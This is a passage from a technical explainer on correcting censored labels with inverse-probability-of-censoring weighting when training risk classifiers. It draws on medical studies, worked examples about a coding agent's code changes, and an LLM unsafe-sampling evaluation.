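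For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, a logistic regression that ignored censoring predicted risks between 2.2% and 5.8%, a neural network between 2.4% and 7.2%, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) between 2.9% and 9.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 placed above a treatment threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it under another model.

Censoring explains only part of that reclassification. QRISK3 has errors of its own, and models that ignored censoring also disagreed with one another. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without the undetermined patients, the level of individual predictions changed, but the variation between models did not. So censoring probably accounts for most of the downward shift, and the choice of model probably accounts for much of the variation around it.

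Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured the opposite error. Their American records, restricted to regular adult patients without diabetes, covered 172,571 people and 4,504 first cardiovascular events. They trained Bayesian networks, which represent how risk factors depend on one another, on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest. They dropped the undetermined cases when training some networks and used inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting for others. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the five-year risk was 2.61%.

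| Model | Average predicted risk | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, undetermined cases dropped | 5.60% | 0.837 |
| Simple network, weighted | 2.67% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, undetermined cases dropped | 5.34% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, weighted | 2.45% | 0.849 |
| Cox model | 2.12% | 0.839 |

The averaged network combines several models of different complexity, and the C-index is a version of AUROC adapted to censored data. Dropping the undetermined cases doubled the predicted risk, while the C-index stayed within 0.006 of the weighted version's. The study defined low risk as below 5%, so dropping these cases moved the average patient from the low-risk group to the moderate-risk group.

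The formula for dropping unfinished records predicts an error of about that size. Suppose patients left at a steady pace, so that 29% were still under observation after five years, and events also occurred at a steady pace. An event within the five years would then have about a 64.5% chance of being recorded, and a patient with no event would have a 29% chance of being observed for the full five years. Dropping unfinished records multiplies the odds of an event by the ratio of these chances, about 2.2, which raises a risk of 2.61% to 5.6%. Real patients did not leave that evenly, and the match with the simple network is partly luck, but an analyst could make the same rough estimate for a log of AI actions before training a model.

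Net reclassification improvement, one of the study's measures, was higher for the model with the larger error. It compares two models by counting how often one puts patients who had an event into a higher risk group than the other does, and patients who had none into a lower one. The two groups of patients count equally, however rare events are, so a model that exaggerates everybody's risk gains a lot from the few patients with events. Against the Cox model, the simple network scored 10.86% when trained without undetermined cases, which doubled its risk estimates, and 8.18% when weighted. The paper warns against using the measure unless both models are reasonably well calibrated.

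Largely the same research team later compared weighting with simpler ways of handling censoring in several kinds of machine-learning model, again for five-year cardiovascular risk. According to Reps and colleagues' summary, discrimination was similar across methods and calibration was better with weighting. The agreement with the earlier study is reassuring, but the two studies share most of their team and the same kind of outcome.

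### Autism and ADHD: when the ranking fails too

Loh found a case where short records disrupted the ranking, which had seemed to stay more or less intact for heart disease and nausea. The study used the records of 43,536 children born from 2014 to 2020 to predict four diagnoses from the first months or years of life. The models used data up to the age of 15 months for autism and up to the age of three for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The records ended in June 2023, so no child born after June 2016 had been observed to the age of seven, which is less than a year past the average age of an ADHD diagnosis.

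Loh compared an ordinary classifier with a discrete-time network. The classifier learned to predict whether a diagnosis appeared in the record, and children without one were labeled 0. The discrete-time network predicts the chance of diagnosis in each of several time intervals, so it can learn from a short record up to the point where the record stops. Both networks processed the medical history in the same way and differed only in their final layer and in what they learned to predict.

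To compare them fairly, Loh used an age-specific AUROC. It contrasts children diagnosed by a given age with children still under observation and undiagnosed after that age, and excludes those whose records ended earlier.

| Diagnosis | Age | Ordinary classifier | Discrete-time network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 5 years | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ADHD | 7 years | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Repeated ear infections | 1 year | 0.73 | 0.72 |
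| Food allergy | 1 year | 0.77 | 0.74 |

For the two early horizons, the ordinary classifier did as well as the network or slightly better. For ADHD, it did no better than chance (95% interval 0.40 to 0.54). But its standard AUROC for ADHD, which treats every undiagnosed child as a true negative, was 0.75, against 0.64 for the discrete-time network, so an analyst who relied on that measure would have chosen the wrong model.

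The ordinary classifier did well on the standard measure because it tended to give lower scores to children with shorter records, who rarely had an ADHD diagnosis yet. For ADHD, the child with the shorter record got the lower score in nearly three quarters of pairs (a concordance of 0.734, where 0.5 would mean no link between score and record length).

The features did not include dates, but medical codes and tests change over the years, so they may have revealed the child's birth year. This would also explain the 0.47, because the children observed past age seven without a diagnosis were among the oldest in the data, and the classifier tended to give older children higher scores.

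Filtering the training data only partly helped. The figure of 0.734 fell to 0.625 when Loh trained on children born by 2018, and to 0.605 when Loh trained only on children with at least five years on record.

The four diagnoses differ in more than timing, so Loh also ran an experiment on ear infections alone. Most ear infections occur early enough to appear in the records, so the true labels were largely known. Loh shortened the training records so that none ran past age 1.2 years, and tested the models on the original data. The ordinary classifier now predicted risks that were too low and ranked children less well than before. The discrete-time network stayed well calibrated and ranked them about as well as it had with full records. Only the length of the records had changed, so censoring caused the classifier's decline.

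The ADHD result needs some caution. It comes from one health system with 618 diagnosed children, about a fifth of them in the test set. Loh's classifier also predicted a diagnosis at any time on record rather than by a fixed age, so older children, who had longer records, had more chances to be labelled as diagnosed, even after the age of seven. A classifier with a fixed horizon would not have that extra problem, and its ranking might be less affected.

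### Why calibration fails before ranking

Any undetermined case distorts the average prediction, but the ranking gets worse only when the distortion differs between kinds of case. In the nausea simulation with random loss, AUROC never changed by more than about 0.03, even where the average prediction halved or tripled. The ranking failed when the sickest patients left first, and when ADHD diagnoses came late and the youngest children had the shortest records.

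Logs of AI actions are likely to have both problems. If the test labels have the same gaps as the training labels, a good AUROC on them may not show that the ranking is right.

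## How does weighting by the inverse probability of censoring correct the labels?

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW) gives undetermined cases no weight and makes up for them by counting similar actions more than once. In the example of 1,000 changes, 900 had caused no harm by day 30, and observation then stopped for a random half of them. Each of the 450 changes still under observation can therefore count twice, once for itself and once for a similar change whose record ended. Pollsters likewise count each young person's reply twice when only half of the young people they contact reply.

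James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky introduced the method in 1992, in a book on AIDS epidemiology. Their main result was a general theorem about estimation from incomplete data. According to Robins (1996), in *Locally Efficient Median Regression with Random Censoring and Surrogate Markers*, the theorem requires that whether a value is missing deppends only on information the analyst has, and that the probability of a complete record stays above a fixed positive number. For censored data, these conditions correspond to conditionally independent censoring and positivity.

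Strawderman and Baer (2023), in *On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations*, traced the idea, which is older than its name, to a 1967 paper by Bradley Efron. He described a procedure called redistribution to the right. Every record starts with a weight of 1. When a record ends without harm, its weight passes in equal parts to the records still under observation and free of harm. In the earlier example of ten changes, three records ended after day 30 while six others continued, so the weight of each of the six rose to 1.5. The defect on day 10 kept its weight of 1 and the defect on day 45 had a weight of 1.5. Together they make up 2.5 of the total weight of 10, which gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 25%.

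### The weight

The weight of 1.5 is one over G, since six of the nine changes stayed under observation after day 30. In general, an action's weight is one over the probability that observation lasted long enough for its label to become known:

| What the record holds | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at time T, no later than τ | 1 | 1/G(T\|x) |
| No harm by τ, and observation reached τ | 0 | 1/G(τ\|x) |
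| No harm seen, and observation ended before τ | unknown | 0 |

Overgaard (2025), in *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods*, calls the method's name a misnomer because the probability it uses is that of observing the outcome, not of censoring.

Since G never increases with time, a harmless action gets at least as much weight as any harmful action with the same x. Dropping the undetermined cases overrepresents early harms, and the weights offset this. A change whose first defect appears on day 120 gets the weight 1/G(90|x), because its label of 0 was already certain on day 90.

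In the example of 1,000 changes, G is 1 up to day 30 and 0.5 afterward:

| | Changes | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by day 30 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Harm between day 30 and day 90 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| No harm by day 90 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Undetermined | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 |

The estimated risk is 200/1,000, or 20%, which is the true rate. Counting the undetermined cases as harmless gave 15%, and dropping them gave 27.3%.

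Weighting also restores the correct order of kinds A and B, which both shortcuts and the splitting method reversed. Kind A has 200 observed harms, all by day 30 and each with a weight of 1, and 400 harmless changes, each with a weight of 2. Its estimated risk is therefore 200/1,000, or 20%. Kind B has 40 early harms with a weight of 1, and 100 late harms and 380 harmless changes with a weight of 2, so its estimated risk is 240/1,000, or 24%.

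### Why the weighted loss leads to the true risk

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the log loss, which is −ln p for an action with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an action with label 0, where p is the predicted risk. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* gives a short proof that the weights above make the expected loss the same as it would be with complete labels.

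Take actions with features x. The share that causes harm at time u is dF(u|x). Under conditionally independent censoring, a fraction G(u|x) of these is still under observation at u, and each has the weight 1/G(u|x). The share that is harmless at τ is 1 − F(τ|x), a fraction G(τ|x) of these is still under observation, and each has the weight 1/G(τ|x). Undetermined cases add nothing. The expected weighted loss is therefore

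−ln p × ∫₀^τ [G(u|x) / G(u|x)] dF(u|x) − ln(1 − p) × [G(τ|x) / G(τ|x)] × (1 − F(τ|x))

= −F(τ|x) ln p − (1 − F(τ|x)) ln(1 − p)

The last line is the expected log loss with every label known, and its minimum is at p = F(τ|x).

Independence justifies the G in each numerator. If harmful actions tended to disappear just before their harm, the fraction still under observation would be smaller than G(u|x), and the two terms would not cancel. Positivity allows the division. It is enough that G(τ|x) is above zero, because G is at least as large at every earlier time. The agent version released 30 days ago fails this condition. The proof also treats G as known, so errors in an estimated G carry over to the predictions. (A later section covers what happens when the assumptions fail or the weights become very large.)

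The argument applies to any loss that is a sum over actions, such as the squared error, and not only to the log loss. Overgaard notes that, under the two assumptions, the average weight of an action is exactly 1 whatever its event time and features. Weighting therefore leaves the expected value of any such loss unchanged.

Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, derived a censoring weight from importance sampling, a general method for learning about one population from a sample of another. Importance sampling weights each example by its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sample. For censored data, the target population is the records as they would be without censoring, and the ratio is one over the censoring survival function.

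### The link to the Kaplan–Meier estimator

Redistribution to the right had to give the Kaplan–Meier answer in the example of ten changes. Glen Satten and Somnath Datta proved in 2001 that the Kaplan–Meier estimate of risk equals a weighted average of observed harms if the analyst also estimates G with a Kaplan–Meier curve. Strawderman and Baer give a shorter proof.

Let n be the number of actions, n_j the number still under observation and harmless just before time t_j, and d_j the number that cause harm at t_j. Let S(t_j−) and G(t_j−) be the two Kaplan–Meier curves just before t_j. An action is still in the data if neither harm nor the end of observation has removed it, and the two curves split the remaining share between them exactly:

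n_j / n = S(t_j−) × G(t_j−)

At t_j, the curve S falls by S(t_j−) × d_j / n_j. Replacing S(t_j−) with n_j / (n × G(t_j−)) cancels n_j, so the fall is d_j / (n × G(t_j−)). Adding up all the falls until τ gives

1 − S(τ) = (1/n) × sum over all t_j ≤ τ of d_j / G(t_j−)

So each harm adds its weight divided by n. In the example, six of the ten changes are left just before day 45, and that fraction, 0.6, equals 0.9 × 6/9.

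So an analyst who wants only the overall risk gains nothing from weighting, because the Kaplan–Meier curve already gives that risk. But weighting gives each record its own weight, and a classifier can use the weighted records to learn how risk varies with x. The weights can also use a G that depends on x, which the plain curve cannot. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* that the exact equality then generally no longer holds.

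### From records to weights

Weighting lets analysts use ordinary classification software, which is useful because survival versions of new methods tend to come years later. Piller and colleagues count seven years between the first random forests and a version for censored data, and six years before the boosting library XGBoost could fit a survival model.

The first step is to estimate G, treating the end of observation as the event. Piller and colleagues use a single Kaplan–Meier curve from the training data, which is adequate if observation ends at the same rate for every kind of action. If the rates differ, one can follow Overgaard and compute a separate curve for each group, such as each coding agent. With many features, a Cox model can estimate how each one affects the rate at which observation ends, and a random survival forest, which averages many survival trees, can pick up combinations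 of features. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026), for example, estimates G with a Cox model, raises any value below 0.02 to 0.02 so that no weight exceeds 50, and then fits a weighted logistic regression at a fixed horizon.

This step is easier when all censoring is administrative, because G(t|x) is then the share of actions with features x that the agent took at least t days before extraction.

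Ties need care because logs often record time in whole days, so some changes can show defects on the same day that observation ends for others. Suppose that, of ten new changes, two show a defect on day 30 and observation ends for four others that day. Of the remaining four, one shows a defect on day 45 and three are clean on day 90. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk is 1 − 8/10 × 3/4, or 40%. An analyst who estimates G by merely swapping the roles of defects and censoring in the Kaplan–Meier formula gets 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 after day 30. But the two changes with defects on day 30 could no longer lose their labels that day, so the denominator should exclude them, which gives the correct value of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

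With G at 0.5, the two early defects weigh 1 each, and the late defect and the three clean changes weigh 2 each, so the risk is 4/10, or 40%. With G at 0.6, the weighted share of harm is 42.3%. Strawderman and Baer show that the simple swap is reliable only without such ties. Their easy fix is to compute the Kaplan–Meier curve for harm first, then divide the share of actions still under observation and harmless by that curve. Here, that gives G = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

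Records that end exactly at the horizon also need a consistent rule. Overgaard treats their labels as known, while *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* gives them a weight of zero. Either rule works if G is defined to match it. Under Overgaard's rule, G(90) is the probability of being observed for at least 90 days, and under the other rule it is the probability of being observed for more than 90 days.

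The analyst should also use the weights in every choice between models, such as how deep a tree may grow or when to stop training a neural network. In the example of 1,000 changes, if the analyst weights the training data but compares models on unweighted validation data, the comparison favors models that predict 27.3%. Piller and colleagues recommend reusing quantities estimated on the training data when preparing the test data, which for IPCW means applying the same G. A later section covers weighted scores for the final test more fully.

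### How classifiers use the weights

Logistic regression multiplies each action's contribution to the log loss by its weight. If the model has a constant term, the fitted model's weighted average prediction equals the weighted share of harms, which is 20% in the example of 1,000 changes.

A decision tree divides the actions into groups and predicts the share that lead to harm in each group. A weighted tree adds up the records' weights instead of counting records, both when it chooses where to split and when it calculates the shares. If it splits the earlier data into kinds A and B, it therefore predicts 20% for A and 24% for B.

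Neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees, improve their predictions step by step. The correction from each action is proportional to its weight times the difference between the prediction and the label. If the current prediction is 0.2, an early harm with a weight of 1 contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and a late harm with a weight of 2 contributes 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6.

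Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the best-fitting predictions unchanged, but it can change the fitted model if the program adds a penalty for complexity to the total loss, as many do. With 1,000 records, the penalty is 1,000 times as strong relative to the data when the weights add up to 1 as when they add up to 1,000.

Some classifiers don't accept weights, so *Stacked inverse probability of censoring weighted bagging* (Gonzalez Ginestet, Kotalik and colleagues, 2021) builds the weights into the data. Bagging means drawing many random samples from the training data with replacement, training a classifier on each and averaging their predictions. Here, an action's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. An average sample of 1,000 from the earlier example contains 100 early harms, 100 late harms, 800 harmless changes and no undetermined cases. Every record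 in the sample counts equally, so any classifier can learn from it. Gonzalez Ginestet and colleagues also combine different kinds of bagged classifier into one prediction. They applied the method to a Swedish HIV register to predict which patients' treatment would fail to keep the virus undetectable for at least two years.

A change with a weight of 2 is still only one observation, so standard formulas for uncertainty can be wrong. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* proposes a correction that works with any classifier. The analyst scales the weights w_i to add up to 1, retrains without each action in turn, and records how far the prediction p moves:

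Var(p) = sum over all i of (1 − w_i) × (p − p₋ᵢ)²

Here p₋ᵢ is the prediction without action i. In simulations and in German transplant data, weighted classifiers gave less certain predictions than survival models did, because a label of 0 or 1 discards the exact time of the event.

### At which time should the analyst evaluate G?

The weights above evaluate G at the time of harm for harmful actions and at the horizon for harmless ones. A simpler scheme keeps only the actions whose C is at least τ, harmful or not, and gives each the weight 1/G(τ|x). In the example of 1,000 changes, this means removing all the short records, which also gave 20%. But this scheme ignores the 50 harms already seen in those records. It also requires knowing C for harmful actions, which analysts often do only under administrative censoring.

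*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes another option, which is to weight only the cases known to be event-free at the horizon and subtract their weighted share from 1 to get the risk. In the example, 400 harmless changes with a weight of 2 count as 800 out of 1,000, so the risk is 20%. To select low-risk cancer patients, the paper instead weights the observed events, each according to when it occurred.

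With plenty of data, both approaches give the same answer. Chen and colleagues compared their precision in smaller samples. They simulated data in which two features affected both the event and the censoring, and calculated the weights from the true G, so the results contain no error from estimating it. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) in percentage points, from 1,000 simulated samples of 500 cases, with 45% of events observed:

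| Method | Early horizon (true risk 6.5%) | Middle horizon (40.2%) | Late horizon (68.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight events, each at its own time | 1.3 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Weight event-free cases at the horizon | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Weighted Kaplan–Meier curve | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The weighted Kaplan–Meier curve recalculates the weights at each event time and applies them to both the events and everyone still under observation. It did best at every horizon and, unlike the other two methods, never gave a risk below 0% or above 100%. But it estimates one curve for a whole group and does not provide fixed weights for training a classifier.

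The early horizon is the most relevant for rare harms. At that horizon, weighting the events was more than twice as precise as weighting the event-free cases, probably because weighting the event-free cases involves adding up uneven weights for about 93% of the population rather than 6.5%. The usual classifier weights cover both groups and are effectively divided by their total, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

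The simulation also shows why G should depend on x when censoring depends on x. With 5,000 cases, the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve still understated the risk at the late horizon by 8.6 points, while every weighted method had an average error below 0.1 points.

The weight that Vogel and colleagues derive does not suit predicting harm within a fixed time. They want to predict the event time rather than a label at a horizon, so their weight is zero unless the event was observed. Most code changes never cause a defect, so a classifier trained with such weights would learn almost entirely from harmful changes. Chen and colleagues tested estimators that also use only observed events, with a cut-off after which nobody was under observation. The true share of cases still event-free at the late horizon was 31.7%, but the basic version of the estimator settled at 9.2%, and larger samples did not help.

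Analysts can also apply the weight to the label alone. Every action stays in the training data. Harms seen by τ get the label 1/G(T|x) instead of 1, and all other actions, including undetermined cases, get the label 0. In the example of 1,000 changes, the labels add up to 100 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 200, so their average is 0.2. *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data* uses such labels to draw a smooth curve of risk against a single feature. Weighting the label requires software that accepts labels above 1, and many classifiers do not. Overgaard compared this method with weighting the whole record and with pseudo-observations, which a later section covers, and found that the most precise method depends on the pattern of censoring.

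### An experiment in which researchers set G themselves

Researchers who run an experiment can choose G instead of estimating it, as analysts of past records must. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Time-to-unsafe-sampling is the number of responses a model generates to a prompt until one is unsafe, for example toxic. The prompt replaces the action, and the number of responses replaces the number of days. C is the number of responses the researchers are prepared to generate and check. Censoring is hard to avoid because a well-trained model may give an unsafe response to a prompt only once in a million attempts.

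The researchers wanted a lower bound for each prompt such that, for 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound. A model trained on 500 responses per prompt proposed the bounds. The researchers then adjusted them on a separate set of prompts by measuring how often an unsafe response came before the bound. Testing a bound of 400 can take 400 responses, so testing every prompt would have taken too many. Instead, they assigned each prompt a probability π and used it to decide at random whether to sample responses up to the proposed bound or not at all. Each sampled prompt had the weight 1/π, which had no estimation error because the researchers had chosen π themselves.

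The researchers set the probabilities to make the average weight as small as the budget allowed, since larger weights make the result less precise. Prompts with longer bounds use more of the budget, so they got a lower probability. If one bound is four times as long as another, its prompt is half as likely to be selected, unless the budget is large enough to make one of them certain to be selected. The researchers also capped the bounds, which limits the weights. For example, with a cap of 200 responses and an average budget of 20 responses per prompt, no weight can exceed 10.

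In a test on 100,000 synthetic prompts, this design kept coverage close to the 90% target at all budgets and varied little over 20 runs. A simpler design, which drew the number of responses at random regardless of the prompt, fell far short of 90% when the budget was small. The second test used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The small model Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and an automatic classifier checked the results for toxicity. Coverage was again close to 90% at every budget, while the unadjusted bounds were too cautious. The guarantee holds on average across prompts, but Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group selected for its high or low bounds. A guardrail that lets through only the safest-looking prompts selects such a group.

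The number of responses may depend on the prompt, but the researchers have to set it before sampling begins. They can still stop at the first unsafe response, because T is then known. Stopping for any other reason connected with the responses would make C depend on T and violate conditionally independent censoring. Suppose 20 of 100 similar prompts would produce an unsafe response within ten attempts, and a tester stops sampling ten of those 20 after a borderline response. The other 90 prompts get known labels, and ten of those labels are unsafe. If the tester treats the stops as random, each known label gets a weight of 100/90, and the estimated risk is 11.1% instead of 20%.

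The operator of a coding agent could use the same design if following every change for 90 days is too expensive. The operator would randomly select changes to follow for the full 90 days, with probabilities based only on what is known at the merge, and keep watching the selected changes regardless of any early signs.

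## When do the weights themselves give wrong answers?

An operator who chooses at random which changes to follow knows G exactly. Most analysts have to estimate G from records that ended for reasons outside their control, and their estimates can be wrong. Even a perfect G doesn't help if no records for some kind of action reach the horizon, or if observation tends to end because harm is about to occur.

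### G leaves out a feature that affects censoring

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes in its operator's own repositories and 1,000 in customers' repositories. In each group, 10% of the changes cause harm by day 30 and 20% by day 90. The operator watches all of its own repositories for 90 days. Customers share 90 days of logs for a random 20% of changes and 30 days of logs for the rest.

Of the 1,800 changes that are clean on day 30, 1,080 stay under observation, so a single Kaplan–Meier curve for both kinds of repository gives an estimate of 0.6 for G from then on. The true values are 1 for the operator's repositories and 0.2 for the customers'.

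| | Own repositories | Customers' repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by day 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm seen after day 30 | 100 | 20 |
| No harm by day 90 | 800 | 160 |
| Risk with pooled G (later weights 1/0.6) | 266.7/1,600 = 16.7% | 133.3/400 = 33.3% |
| Risk with separate G (later weights 1 and 5) | 200/1,000 = 20% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

With the pooled G, customers' changes look twice as risky as the operator's own. The weighted share of harm across both kinds is still 400/2,000, or 20%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The plain average of the predictions over all 2,000 changes, including undetermined ones, is 25%, while the Kaplan–Meier risk is 20%. Comparing these two figures would reveal the problem here, but the comparison can miss errors that cancel out across groups.

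*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* derives the bias that errors in G cause in an estimator that weights only the observed events. The bias is roughly proportional to the relative error in G at the times when events happen, and it does not depend on the number of patients. Even so, Kvamme and Borgan note that researchers who weight evaluation scores by G usually estimate it with a Kaplan–Meier curve that ignores every feature.

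The remedy is to let G depend on whatever ended the records, such as the customer, the contract or the logging system. If records end for several unrelated reasons, each reason may need its own model. Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight*, simulated breast cancer patients whose records could end because they left the study or because they departed from the treatment plan being examined. Fitting one model to both kinds of ending biased the results in some scenarios. Separate models worked well, but multiplying their probabilities sometimes produced extreme weights.

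An analyst can divide the data only so finely. Each added feature leaves fewer actions in each group, which makes the estimate of G noisier, and eventually some groups have no action that reached the horizon.

### No action of some kind reaches the horizon

Weighting cannot recover the 90-day risk of the agent version released 30 days ago, because none of its changes has a label of 0 to weight up. Suppose the analyst pools its 500 changes with the old version's 500 and estimates a single G, which is 0.5 after day 30. If the classifier's features include the version, it still predicts 100% for the new version, and its prediction for the old version falls from the correct 20% to 15.8%.

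Estimating G separately for each version does not solve this. G is then 1 throughout for the old version, and for the new one it is 1 up to day 30 and 0 afterward. Every known label gets a weight of 1, so the result is the same as dropping the undetermined cases. Kvamme and Borgan show that the same happens with any features that reveal when each record will end.

A better model of censoring can therefore make the predictions worse. If the classifier does not use the version, the pooled G gives 20% for every change, while the version-specific G gives 27.3%. Including the version in G makes one of the two assumptions behind weighting, conditionally independent censoring, more plausible, but it violates the other, positivity.

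The pooled figure of 20% is correct for the new version only if changes that are clean on day 30 go on to cause harm at the old version's rate, which was 50 out of 450, or 11.1%. This is an extrapolation, and others that fit the records equally well can give different figures. If only 5% of the new version's changes had caused harm by day 30, applying the old version's rate to the rest would give a 90-day risk of 5% + 95% × 11.1%, or 15.6%. Assuming instead that half of all harm comes in the first 30 days, as it did with the old version, would give 10%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how the versions differ, for example whether the new one avoids only the obvious mistakes that users notice early.

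A survival model can estimate a 90-day risk for the new version too, but only by extrapolating. Voinot and colleagues found that predicting outcomes from a model gave stable estimates even where data were sparse, and suggest that this was partly because their simulated data suited the model. When they used a Weibull outcome model instead, substantial bias remained even with 8,000 patients.

Before training, the analyst can count how many actions of each kind remained under observation until the horizon. If the count for a kind is zero, it is safest to predict harm within a shorter horizon, here 30 days, or to withhold predictions for that kind until some of its actions have reached day 90.

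### A few actions carry very large weights

Even when positivity holds, there may be too little data for a precise estimate. Suppose that, of 1,000 similar changes, a random 2% have 90-day records and the rest have 30-day records. As before, 100 cause harm by day 30. Of the other 900, only 18 are still observed after day 30, and each has a weight of 50. On average, two of the 18 cause harm by day 90, which gives the correct risk of 20%, but one more or one fewer would shift the estimate by five percentage points.

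A common way to estimate the loss is to divide the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (100 + 18 × 2,500), or about 22, so the 118 known labels carry about as much information as 22 equally weighted ones.

Analysts often truncate such weights by setting every weight above some cap to the cap. Kvamme and Borgan give the example of a cap of 100, which means that no case can stand for more than 100 cases. Truncation reduces the variance of the estimate and introduces a bias, and the balance depends on the cap:

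| Cap | One late harm among the 18 | Two (the average) | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (weights of 50) | 15.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 25 | 22.7% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| 1 (the same as dropping undetermined cases) | 85.6% | 86.4% | 87.3% |

Truncation adds more error than it removes here. A cap of 25 narrows the spread from 10 points to 9 but adds a bias of 7 points. Truncation works better when the extreme weights belong to a few isolated actions in a well-observed dataset, because capping them then reduces the noise and changes little else.

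In a weighted classifier, truncation can only raise the estimated risk for actions with the same x. Harmless actions have the largest weights, so the cap reduces their share of the total weight. Truncation can only lower the estimated risk in estimators that weight only the observed harms and divide by the total number of actions. With a cap of 25, such an estimator gives (100 + 2 × 25) / 1,000, or 15%. *Distribution-Free Selection* applies mild truncation to an estimator of this kind, so any resulting bias would make its patients look safer than they are.

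Trying several caps shows how much the predictions depend on the cap. If they change substantially, the horizon is probably too long for the data, and a better remedy is to follow more actions for the full period.

### Observation ends because harm is coming

Suppose an operator suspects that an agent is causing trouble and switches off both the agent and its monitoring. The changes the agent has already merged stay in place and can still break something. These changes are probably more dangerous than similar ones that are still monitored, so the assumption of conditionally independent censoring fails.

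Nobody can detect this from the records alone. In the example of 1,000 changes, the true risk is 20% if 50 of the 450 undetermined changes go on to cause harm, and 45% if 300 do. The records and the weighted estimate of 20% are the same in both cases.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this in general. The paper considers an animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential time of death, and researchers observe only the earliest. The same mathematics applies to T and C. For any observed data, Tsiatis constructs a model with independent times that would produce exactly the same data. The model assumes that, at each moment, actions that have left observation have the same rate of harm as those still under observation. A model with independent censoring can therefore always fit the data perfectly, so its fit is no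 evidence that censoring is independent.

One of the paper's examples has

P(T > t, C > s) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2s − 0.02ts)

In this example, the true probability of an event by time 5 is 39%, but an analyst who had unlimited data and assumed independence would calculate 53%. The estimate is too high because the cases that would stay under observation longest are the riskiest. If observation instead ended when trouble was suspected, the estimate would be too low.

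One remedy is to record the reason for the suspicion. Suppose that by day 30 an alert has gone off for 100 of the 900 clean changes. Of these 100, 60 will cause harm by day 90, as will 40 of the other 800, so the true risk is again 20%. The operator stops monitoring 80 of the changes with an alert and 400 of those without one, and the alert is the only link between monitoring and later harm. With one G for all 900, the estimated risk is 16.9%. If G depends on the alert, the changes still under observation have a weight of 5 with an alert and 2 without, and the estimate is 20%. The weights can use the alert even though it comes after the action, which rules it out as a feature for the classifier. Voinot and colleagues use this approach for medical measurements that change during follow-up. The approach fails if the operator acted on a suspicion that nobody recorded.

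Without any assumption about censoring, the data still give worst-case bounds. The lowest possible risk treats every undetermined case as harmless, and the highest treats every one as harmful. For the 1,000 changes, the bounds are 150/1,000 and 600/1,000, so the risk lies between 15% and 60%. The width of this range equals the share of undetermined cases. An analyst can get bounds for each x by training two classifiers, one with all undetermined cases labeled 0 and one with all of them labeled 1. (Both classifiers still have the usual estimation error.)

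A guardrail with a 5% threshold could safely allow an action if the upper bound on its risk were below 5%, but this would never happen with 45% of cases undetermined. Milder assumptions narrow the range. If the undetermined changes are at least as dangerous as those that stayed under observation, the lower bound rises to 20%. If they are also at most three times as dangerous, at most 150 of them cause harm, and the upper bound falls to 30%. These assumptions about relative danger have to come from knowledge of why monitoring stopped.

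Another approach specifies how T and C depend on each other, often through a copula, a function that links two distributions. According to *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025), analysts often need some added assumption of this kind because of Tsiatis's result. The data generally cannot confirm the chosen form of dependence, so it is best to try several.

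Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) measured what happens when analysts wrongly assume that censoring is independent, in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*. They compared pairs of survival models by their average squared prediction error, using simulated samples of 1,000 cases. With independent censoring, 95% confidence intervals from weighting contained the true difference between the models 95% of the time. With strong dependence, the intervals contained it only 21% or 7% of the time, depending on the direction of the dependence. A larger sample would only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

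They also computed worst-case bounds for three real datasets. For mortgage repayments, where only 0.4% of records ended before the horizon without an event, the bounds confirmed the ranking of models that weighting had given. For music service subscriptions (22.4%) and spells of unemployment (56.3%), the bounds could not confirm any ranking, though the weighted rankings may still be right. Independence was fairly plausible in the music data, where all censoring was administrative. It is more doubtful in the unemployment data, because the study counted people who took part-time jobs as censored, and those people may have had worse prospects of finding full-time work.

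### A change is reverted before it can do harm

A revert that removes any chance of later harm is a competing event, so the change gets the label 0. Treating the revert as censoring instead estimates what would have happened if nobody had reverted anything.

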